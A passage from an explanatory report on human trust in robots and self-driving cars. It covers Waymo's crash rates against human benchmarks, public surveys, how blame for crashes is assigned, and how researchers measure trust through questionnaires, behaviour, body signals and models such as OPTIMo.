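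### Looks and manners

People form expectations of a robot before it moves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do, which the robot breaks if its abilities fall short. Pagliarani and colleagues cite studies in which cute faces made robots seem more trustworthy and exposure to fictional robots raised people's expectations of real ones. In a study of caregiving, one short encounter with a soft gripper increased trust in robots. But a soft gripper can still press too hard if its controller fails.

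Expectations of a robot can stay too low because people who avoid it do not see it succeed. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that modest expectations lead to less disappointment, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that people who were told a machine was less reliable than it was continued to underestimate it. It is safer to give a robot an appearance that matches its abilities.

A robot's manner can also raise trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot that worked without a hidden human operator. In one puzzle, participants identified a suspect among 24 faces by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the other, they searched technical logs for clues and could ask for help. The robot encouraged and guided some participants when they seemed stuck or frustrated, and gave the rest only brief check-ins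 and direct answers.

The main analysis covers the 24 sessions in which the robot understood enough of what people said. Participants rated their trust in the robot on two questionnaires scored from 0 to 100. The responsive robot received average ratings of 67 and 77, and the other robot received 39 and 59. Participants with the responsive robot answered 66 percent of the puzzle questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for those with the other robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

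People had some reason to trust the responsive robot more. Heron and Lau coded the conversations and found helpful guidance in 84 percent of its turns, compared with 68 percent of the other robot's. The groups of 10 and 14 were also too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. The effect on trust is uncertain too. When Heron and Lau included the five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the effect shrank to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the intervals around both estimates included zero.

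People's reported trust in a machine does not always match their behavior. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a home robot's visible faults led participants to rate it as less reliable and less trustworthy. They still carried out its requests, including some that invaded somebody's privacy or had irreversible results.

### Shared signals for what a robot can do

Each manufacturer currently invents its own lights, sounds and gestures, so people have to learn a different set with every new robot. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a common set of signals for robots' capabilities and limits, "standardized in the way traffic signals are". Someone who learned the signal for an uncertain grip from a hospital robot would recognise it on a warehouse robot. The researchers also recommend structured first sessions, in which new users see where a robot fails before they use it unsupervised.

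Nobody has tested whether a common set of signals would bring people's trust closer to what robots can do. The snowfall experiments suggest that people would need to be taught what each signal means for their decisions, because participants who saw symbols without being taught this became more trusting but no more accurate. The signals would also have to be true. Manufacturers profit when their robots seem capable, so a standard would need to specify how often a robot must succeed at a task before it may signal that it can do it, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to check.

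## Self-driving cars: a safer record and a wary public

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same American cities, yet most Americans think a car driven by an average person is safer to ride in. Waymo's record is strong for injuries on city streets but much weaker for deaths, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same areas:

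| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes that were not its car's fault, and injuries to people outside the car. Its advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections; human drivers would have had about 404. They also had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with about 169 for human drivers.

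### How Waymo estimates human crashes

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Location greatly affects the benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

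The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is the human rate of one crash per 100 miles. Using one per 200 miles would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers appear to crash twice as often.

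People also fail to report many crashes, whereas companies that run driverless cars must tell the federal government about every crash with an alleged injury. According to a federal estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

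The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it compares Waymo with actual traffic rather than with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them alone is hard to calculate. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re in which 25.3 million Waymo miles led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These rates were 88 and 92 percent below those of all human drivers, and 86 and 90 percent below those of people in the latest generation of cars.

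### What independent researchers found

In January 2026, Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said he had not yet seen an unbiased and transparent analysis of driverless cars' safety. Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method to make human and machine crashes comparable. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After excluding some incidents, such as those on private property, they judged that only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes were, or might be, serious enough to report.

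Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The companies did not report whether anybody was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes, but even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 72 percent lower.

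The advantage was 35 percent in San Francisco and 76 percent in Phoenix. Waymo showed no advantage in crashes with cyclists, but it had only three such crashes, too few to support a conclusion. Teoh and colleagues also had to compare Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas, although Waymo's cars covered only part of each.

The study's judgements are independent, but it relies on company data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, shows why this matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model used to classify the companies' descriptions put only seven of them in that category.

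Jang therefore used the points of contact to determine which vehicle hit the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. These comparisons do not depend on Waymo's mileage figures, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

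Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 28 percent of driverless cars' crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference. This benefits a city, because fewer people are exposed to harm, but it is irrelevant to a person deciding whether to get into the car.

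### Too few deaths to compare

None of these figures shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 221,992 million miles, which is 0.022 per million miles, or one in about 45 million. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about

271.3 × 0.022 = 6 fatal crashes

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles of driving, and were not directly responsible for either. Human drivers would have been in 2.8 over the same distance. But two crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's fatal crash rate precisely, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 2.6 times the human rate.

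Whether Waymo's record on deaths looks better or worse than that of human drivers depends on the benchmark. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, points out that two deaths in 127 million miles is one in about 64 million, which is worse than the American average of one in 80 million. Waymo looks better against the figure of one in 45 million. The national average covers all roads, including freeways, and counts deaths rather than drivers in fatal crashes, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once instead of twice. The 45 million figure is the closer match for Waymo's driving, although it is still based on drivers across whole urban areas.

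More miles since January have not settled the question. If Waymo's cars had been in no further fatal crash by June 2026, their total would still be two, where human drivers would have had six. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 44 fatal crashes over that distance, so if Waymo had 22, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

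Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. A simple count of cars in fatal crashes also reveals little about who was responsible. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The count would include the Waymo, just as it includes human drivers who could not have prevented the crashes they were in.

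### What Americans say about driverless cars

For YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 1,112 American adults answered questions in May 2026 about which car is safer:

| Situation | Human driver | Driverless car | No difference | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding with an average person | 65% | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| Driving yourself | 72% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Meeting the car at a crosswalk | 61% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
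| Riding with an average person, 50 years from now | 34% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

More people expected the widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34 percent) than to reduce them (21 percent). The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on the streets where they now drive. But YouGov asked about "a driverless car" and named no company. Waymo's rivals publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. "Not sure" would have been a sensible answer for someone thinking of another company's car.

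In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71 percent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among the few who had already ridden in one, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else.

Riders may trust driverless cars more because people who already feel comfortable with them are more likely to ride, rather than because the ride changed their minds. Suppose that riding changes nobody's mind. Comfortable riders make up 2 percent of all adults (40 percent of the 5 percent who have ridden), and comfortable people who have never ridden make up 4.75 percent (5 percent of the other 95 percent). About 30 percent of comfortable people have therefore taken a ride, compared with about 3 percent of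 the rest. Comfort would have to make people about nine times as likely to try a driverless car to produce the survey's results, which is quite plausible for a new service in a few cities. Riders may also be younger, richer or fonder of technology than other people.

A better test would offer free rides to people chosen by lottery and ask both winners and losers about their trust before and afterwards. Regional differences are weaker evidence, but they are still useful because few people choose where to live based on access to robotaxis. In YouGov's poll, 22 percent of people in the West, where Waymo has driven most of its miles, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44 percent in the Northeast. But the regions differ in many other ways.

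Even if riding in a self-driving car increases trust, it tells people almost nothing about how often the cars crash. At the rates in Waymo's table, one of its cars is in an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, and a human driver about every 265,000 miles. A passenger should expect a smooth five-mile trip from either. The trip can show that the car brakes gently and stops in the right place, but a much more dangerous car could also do both.

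### How much safer the car has to be

Many people want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they will accept it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half the participants hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of the present level.

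Whether Waymo meets the lower of these standards depends on the measure. Its cars are about 19 times as safe as its benchmark when measured by serious injuries and 5.6 times as safe by all injuries, but only 3.2 times as safe by the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. No measure shows close to a hundredfold improvement. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Liu and others that also found equal safety far from sufficient.

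One explanation is that people compare the car with themselves. Nees (2019) found that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver offers them no improvement. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also trace the demand for extreme safety partly to this belief. A driver who thinks she has a third of the average number of crashes would need a car more than three times as safe as the average driver to expect any improvement. Lee and Moray found that plant operators made the same comparison between trust and self-confidence. Rafe and Das mention national survey evidence that people want less automation for themselves than for others because they think highly of their own driving, not because they view the cars differently.

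Most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose ten people drive the same distance. One often drives drunk and has 11 crashes, while the others have one each. The average is two, so nine of the ten crash half as often as the average driver. A sober, careful driver is therefore right to consider "safer than average" a low standard. But most people cannot tell from experience how much safer they are, because even average drivers seldom have a serious crash. Careful driving also does not prevent other people from running into them.

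YouGov's figures suggest that people's high opinion of their own driving explains only a small part of the public's distrust. The share who thought the human driver safer was 65 percent when that driver was an average person and 72 percent when it was "you." Most Americans would not accept the claim that a driverless car is safer than even an average driver.

The public's wariness also doesn't seem to come from a high opinion of other drivers. In a 2024 Pew survey that Rafe and Das analysed, 49 percent of Americans said that people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier. Those who worried more about bad driving were slightly more favourable to AI drivers. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which made them less favourable to AI drivers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

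### Who gets the blame for a crash

People may demand more safety from a machine because they find harm from a machine harder to accept. Rafe and Das report that Shariff and colleagues list this among the causes of the demand, along with algorithm aversion and a feeling that a human should be in charge even when the outcome is the same. People's objection to machines making moral decisions may also contribute.

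*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) describes experiments in which participants judged hypothetical crashes. In each crash, a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that the public would react too mildly to faulty automation, and that juries would then fail to hold manufacturers to a proper standard.

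Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found the opposite bias. Their participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. They also assigned more blame to the automation and its makers, and awarded the victim more compensation. Liu and Du attribute this partly to the stronger negative feelings the automation's crash aroused. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people made allowance for hard situations but still blamed automated cars more than human drivers.

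The studies measured different things. In the 2020 experiment, participants divided blame for a crash between the driver and the machine, and a careless driver can draw blame away from the machine. In the later experiments, participants compared a machine's mistake with a similar mistake by a person. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so the later results are probably the better guide to how people judge its crashes.

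A real crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved errors by both a human driver and a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under the robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. By Zipper's account, Cruise faced heavy criticism and a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Cruise's conduct after the crash also contributed to the reaction, as California regulators fined it for being less than truthful about what had happened.

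People have some reason to judge a robotaxi's mistake more severely than a human driver's, because they learn something from it about every car that runs the same software, not just about one driver. This justifies a closer investigation, but the victim's injury is no worse than if a person had caused it.

### Is the caution reasonable?

One reason for caution is that the companies control most of the evidence. Waymo publishes more than its rivals and lets anyone download its data, but it does so voluntarily, and Cruise's conduct shows that a company may not be candid when it matters most. Remote staff also help Waymo's cars in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge the cars' safety without knowing how much help they get. The crash record depends on both the cars and the remote staff, and might worsen if the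 fleet grew faster than the staff. An outside auditor concluded that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but that finding does not show how often the cars need help.

A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and Henry Liu notes that its cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Jang's insurance pricing model treats every new city and every new software version as a partly new risk. A city's own crash record counts for only 12 to 46 percent of the model's estimate of its risk, and the rest comes from other data. Koopman would restart the count of miles after every major software update. That would protect people from a bad update but make it nearly impossible for a company that updates often to prove its cars safe.

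California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a video showed one trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it took its cars off freeways in every market. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

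Three Waymos entered the same closed stretch of Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Cars with the same software are especially likely to repeat a mistake, though human drivers might also follow each other into a closure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at the same time and blocked major intersections.

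A good average is less reassuring when cars share a flaw. If each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on any day, together they make about one a day, and almost never ten. If 1,000 robotaxis share a flaw that makes every car fail on one day in 1,000, they also average one serious mistake a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day, and the fleet may have a perfect record for years beforehand. Waymo's record cannot rule out a rare flaw of this kind, however many ordinary miles its cars drive.

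People also have objections that would remain even if the cars had a better safety record. In YouGov's poll, 59 percent named the loss of drivers' jobs as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and 40 percent named confusion over who is liable after a crash. A taxi driver can accept every figure in Waymo's table and still oppose the cars because they threaten her job, and her opposition would not be a sign of undertrust.

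But people get hurt while the public waits for better evidence. The United States had an estimated 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, about 100 a day. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which introducing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

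Waymo's crash rates can be used to estimate how many injury crashes delay would allow. If those rates hold, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes, 20 of them serious or fatal, for every 100 million miles they drive in place of people on similar streets. Zipper objects that robotaxis may increase traffic and so cause more crashes in total. At Waymo's rates, though, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The objection is stronger when a robotaxi replaces a bus ride or a walk, because it then adds a car to the road without removing one.

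In places where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles, the evidence on injuries on city streets is good enough that refusing to ride there for safety reasons looks like undertrust. The same refusal is easier to defend on a freeway, in snow, or in the car of a company that publishes no mileage. California's order made a similar distinction by taking Waymo's cars off the freeways but leaving them on city streets.

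## Measuring trust in human-robot interaction

The surveys on driverless cars asked people which driver was safer, or how comfortable they would feel as passengers. Someone can think a car is safe and still feel uneasy in it, so the two questions can give different impressions of how much people trust the car. Measures of trust in robots have the same problem. Researchers ask people about their trust, observe what they do, or record signals from their bodies. These measures often agree only weakly, so a low score on one does not establish that people distrust a robot.

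Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on whether people trust agents less when they are unsettlingly human-like. It includes 46 studies that used only people's own reports and seven that also observed their decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants responded to pictures or hypothetical situations and never interacted with an agent.

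### What the questionnaires ask

Jian and colleagues published one of the most widely used questionnaires in 2000, for automated systems in general. Others wrote scales for robots. Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (HRI stands for human-robot interaction), and Charalambous and colleagues wrote a scale for people who work beside industrial robots. Malle and Ullman describe a fourth questionnaire, which also covers moral trust, in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). The four ask quite different things:

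| Questionnaire | Sample item | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | "The system is deceptive" | Agree or disagree, from 1 to 7 |
| Schaefer | What percent of the time was the robot reliable? | 0 to 100 percent |
| Malle and Ullman | "Kind" | Rate how well the word describes the robot, or choose "Does Not Fit" |
| Charalambous and colleagues | "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy" | Agree or disagree, from 1 to 5 |

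Jian's questionnaire has 12 statements. The first five express distrust, and the rest are favourable to the system. Critics worry that this order inflates trust scores. A person who has just denied that a machine is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel that she has taken its side, and so agree more strongly with the favourable statements. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order.

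The way researchers combine the answers can also raise the score. Suppose a warehouse worker has just met a delivery robot and has no opinion of it. She strongly disagrees with the five negative statements, because it seems absurd to call a trolley deceptive. After the researchers reverse the scoring of those statements, each counts as 7. She answers the other seven with a neutral 4. Her average is

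(5 × 7 + 7 × 4) / 12 = 5.25

This is well above the midpoint of 4, although she has not said anything good about the robot.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the questionnaire in two studies because it still lacked a comprehensive validation 25 years after its publication. Researchers also often change its wording or drop statements. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily make a validated questionnaire invalid. Many researchers do not use an established scale at all. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of robot studies, 26.5 percent of the papers reviewed used questions written for that study, and 20.6 percent used validated questionnaires. A finding that people trust one robot more than another may therefore depend on which questions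 each study used.

### Trust as a percentage

People using Schaefer's scale estimate what percentage of the time a robot behaves in a certain way, such as being reliable or giving feedback. The full scale is long, so researchers use a 14-item form when they want to measure trust repeatedly. Naderi and colleagues used it after each success, failure and apology by the brick-carrying robot.

The score averages ratings of very different qualities, so it is not an estimate of how often the robot succeeds, although it looks like one. When the robot failed to deliver a brick, the average fell by about 20 points. The rating for whether it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41, while ratings of how friendly and communicative it was fell less. The average alone therefore understates how much the failure damaged people's view of the robot's usefulness. To find out whether trust matches a robot's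 actual success rate, researchers need to score the performance items separately.

### Does moral trust apply to a robot?

Malle and Ullman began with the idea that there are two kinds of trust. We trust some agents because they are capable, and others because they will not take advantage of us. To see whether people think of trust this way, they ran studies in which participants sorted words such as "skilled", "honest" and "responsible" by meaning. In the last study, 92 people sorted 41 words into two to six groups of their own choosing. Although two groups would have meant less work, 74 percent made four or more.

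The names people gave their groups fell into five clusters, which became the parts of the questionnaire: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Each part has four items of one to three words. A ten-item version is short enough to use repeatedly.

People seem to make finer distinctions when they sort words than when they judge a robot. Scores on the five parts often correlate above 0.50, and statistical analyses usually find only two underlying factors, performance and morality. But scores on the parts can still change by different amounts. When participants learned that an agent had been kind, its benevolence score rose more than the others, a difference that the total alone would not show.

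Sociologists doubt that the moral half of trust applies to robots. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who trusts someone accepts that they could betray her for personal gain. A robot can disappoint her by breaking down, but it has no interests to put before hers. On this view, robot researchers who think they are studying trust are studying something closer to people's confidence in a tool. But Wacquez and colleagues acknowledge that people often expect robots to follow social norms and can react to a breach much as they would with a person.

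The "Does Not Fit" option in Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lets participants decide whether an item applies to a robot. People choose it more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. The option keeps meaningless ratings out of the data, but it complicates comparisons. If 30 out of 40 people decline to rate a robot's kindness, the average comes from the ten who find the idea sensible, and they may be the people who like robots most.

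### Judging a robot and feeling safe beside it

Most items on Schaefer's scale have people judge how the robot performed, whereas the industrial scale has them rate how it felt to work with the robot. After participants had solved puzzles with the talking robot, Heron and Lau gave them shortened versions of both scales. Participants answered consistently within each scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for Schaefer's items and 0.95 for the industrial ones.

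Heron and Lau conclude that the feeling of trust depends more on smooth conversation than the judgement does. As speech recognition failed more often, the responsive robot's advantage over the other robot seemed to shrink on the industrial scale but hardly changed on Schaefer's. Their statistics support this conclusion only weakly. The estimated probability that the advantage shrank was 76 percent on the industrial scale and 55 percent on Schaefer's, and the intervals around the two estimates overlapped almost completely. Participants also answered one questionnaire with a slider on a touchpad and the other by clicking on options, which could have made one more precise than the other.

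Neither score was clearly related to how well participants did on the puzzles. The correlations between overall trust and overall accuracy were between 0.05 and 0.19. With 29 participants, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

### One question or many

A single question can sometimes measure trust as well as a long questionnaire. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared a single question about trust with two questionnaires, one of them Malle and Ullman's. All three were about equally sensitive to changes in trust in a simulated COVID-19 triage where the errors were obvious. A single question might do worse when trust changes slowly, or when a robot becomes more competent but less considerate.

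Malle and Ullman accept that one question can be enough to measure trust if it is specific. "Do you trust this robot?" leaves people to guess what they would be trusting it to do. Naderi and colleagues surveyed participants before they met the robot, and about 90 percent agreed that robots are necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for people. Only about a third agreed that "robots can be trusted", and most of the others were neutral. Neutral answers to such a vague statement are not evidence of distrust. The same people might have answered confidently if asked whether they trusted a robot to carry bricks across a room.

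Even a good question about trust has two drawbacks. People usually answer it after the session, when they may have forgotten how their trust rose and fell. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) also points out that asking about trust can change it. Someone who has been working comfortably with a robot may start looking for faults once a researcher asks how much she trusts it.

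Trust questionnaires partly record attitudes that people held before they met the robot. *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI* (2023) describes how researchers often measure people's general readiness to trust, or their dislike of robots, before the session. Without these measurements, researchers who happened to recruit nervous people could mistake their general attitude for a reaction to one robot.

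### What people do

Behaviour shows what people are willing to do when something depends on it, and researchers can record it without interrupting. But the same action can have several causes:

| What researchers observe | How distrust could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over from the robot | She expects it to fail. | She enjoys the task or wants practice. |
| Checking its work often | She doubts its results. | She has time to spare, or an error would be costly. |
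| Rejecting its advice | She thinks the advice is poor. | She thinks she knows better. |
| Responding slowly | She hesitates to go along with it. | The decision is hard, or she was distracted. |
| Keeping her distance | She is afraid it will hit her. | It is large, or she needs room to work. |

The same difficulty applies to finer measures of advice-taking, such as the weight of advice, and to asking people whether they would give a robot another task. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) concludes that researchers who use behaviour to measure trust must first show that it reflects trust in the robot. One way is to change only the robot's reliability and see whether the behaviour changes too. If workers check a robot just as often when it never fails as when it fails every fifth time, they are probably following a habit or a rule.

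Some evidence supports distance as a measure of trust. *What Are We Measuring?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people let an approaching domestic robot come closer as they learned to trust it. Movement in general is harder to interpret. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which people moved more when they were uncomfortable with a robot, and another in which people who lacked confidence in it froze. A worker who stands still could therefore be either relaxed or afraid.

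### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

People can trust a machine that warns of problems in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, as when an operator inspects a pump after a warning. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense used in research on alarms, means not acting when the alarm is silent, as when she gets on with other work until a warning comes. Because "reliance" elsewhere covers both, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

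Suppose two alarms each monitor a pump for 1,000 hours, and a fault occurs in 100 of them. Each alarm is wrong in 50 hours, but they make different mistakes:

| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | 5 | 45 |
| False alarms | 45 | 5 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 95 of 140 (68%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Share of silent hours with a fault | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 45 of 940 (4.8%) |

A sensible operator acts more readily on a warning from Alarm B, but checks the pump less often while Alarm A is silent. A single trust rating could hide this difference, so a researcher would learn more by separately recording how often and how quickly the operator responds to warnings, and how often the operator checks the pump without one.

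False alarms can reduce both compliance with an alarm and reliance on its silence, although in principle they should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance on its silence, but an aid prone to false alarms reduced both. Someone who has answered several false alarms may conclude that the whole device is poor and start checking during the silences too. With a device like Alarm A, those checks would almost never find anything.

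### Signals from the body

Sensors can monitor a person throughout a task. Eye trackers record where she looks and for how long. Electrodes on the skin measure *skin conductance*, which rises when she sweats from stress or excitement. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that recorded all three, along with breathing, while 50 people played a game with a robot. The researchers wanted to separate each person's stable baseline from the trust she learned during the game. This matters because some people sweat or look around more than others whatever a robot does.

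Some models that use these signals seem to work well. For example, Campagna and colleagues call an EEG method for recognising construction workers' trust in robots "highly effective". But such results apply to the task and people in each experiment, and none gives a general figure for how well body signals predict reported trust. Naderi and colleagues chose questionnaires partly because the relationship between trust and the state of the body is complex. Hard thinking, surprise, physical effort and a warm room can also affect the signals.

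A signal can even predict trust ratings well without measuring trust. Suppose an experiment has equal numbers of robot failures and successes. People report low trust after 80 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes. Skin conductance jumps after 90 percent of the failures, because a dropped box makes people start, and after 10 percent of the successes. Otherwise, the jumps have nothing to do with how much a person trusts the robot. A researcher who takes every jump as a sign of low trust will still match people's ratings

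0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time

The sensor has detected people's reaction to the falling box. To find out whether it also detects trust, the researcher would have to look only at the failures and compare the trust reported by people whose skin conductance jumped with the trust reported by everyone else. In this example, the people whose skin conductance jumped would not report less trust.

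Gaze is a similarly ambiguous measure of trust. According to research cited by Campagna and colleagues, people look at a thing for shorter periods as they become more confident and more expert. An experienced worker who barely glances at a robot may trust it, or she may know when to look.

### Estimating trust during a task

If a robot could estimate a person's trust while they worked together, it could slow down or explain itself when trust fell. The best-known attempt is OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek presented in 2015 for people who supervise a robot and can take over from it. OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity. At every step, it uses the robot's latest performance to predict how trust has changed, then corrects the prediction using what the person does, such as taking over, and any trust ratings she gives. The Beta model, by contrast, updates its estimate of trust from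 the robot's successes and failures and does not use takeovers as evidence.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an operator's trust is either high or low, and the model gives an 80 percent chance that it is high. The robot then makes a mistake. The model assumes that one mistake turns a quarter of high-trust operators into low-trust ones, so the chance of high trust falls to 60 percent. Next, the operator takes over. If operators with high trust take over in 20 percent of such situations and operators with low trust in 60 percent, the chance that her trust is high becomes

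(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

If she had let the robot continue, the same calculation would have given (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75. The model therefore learns from inaction as well as from takeovers. OPTIMo itself uses a continuous scale of trust and fits a separate model to each operator, so it can distinguish someone who takes over at the slightest doubt from someone who hardly ever does.

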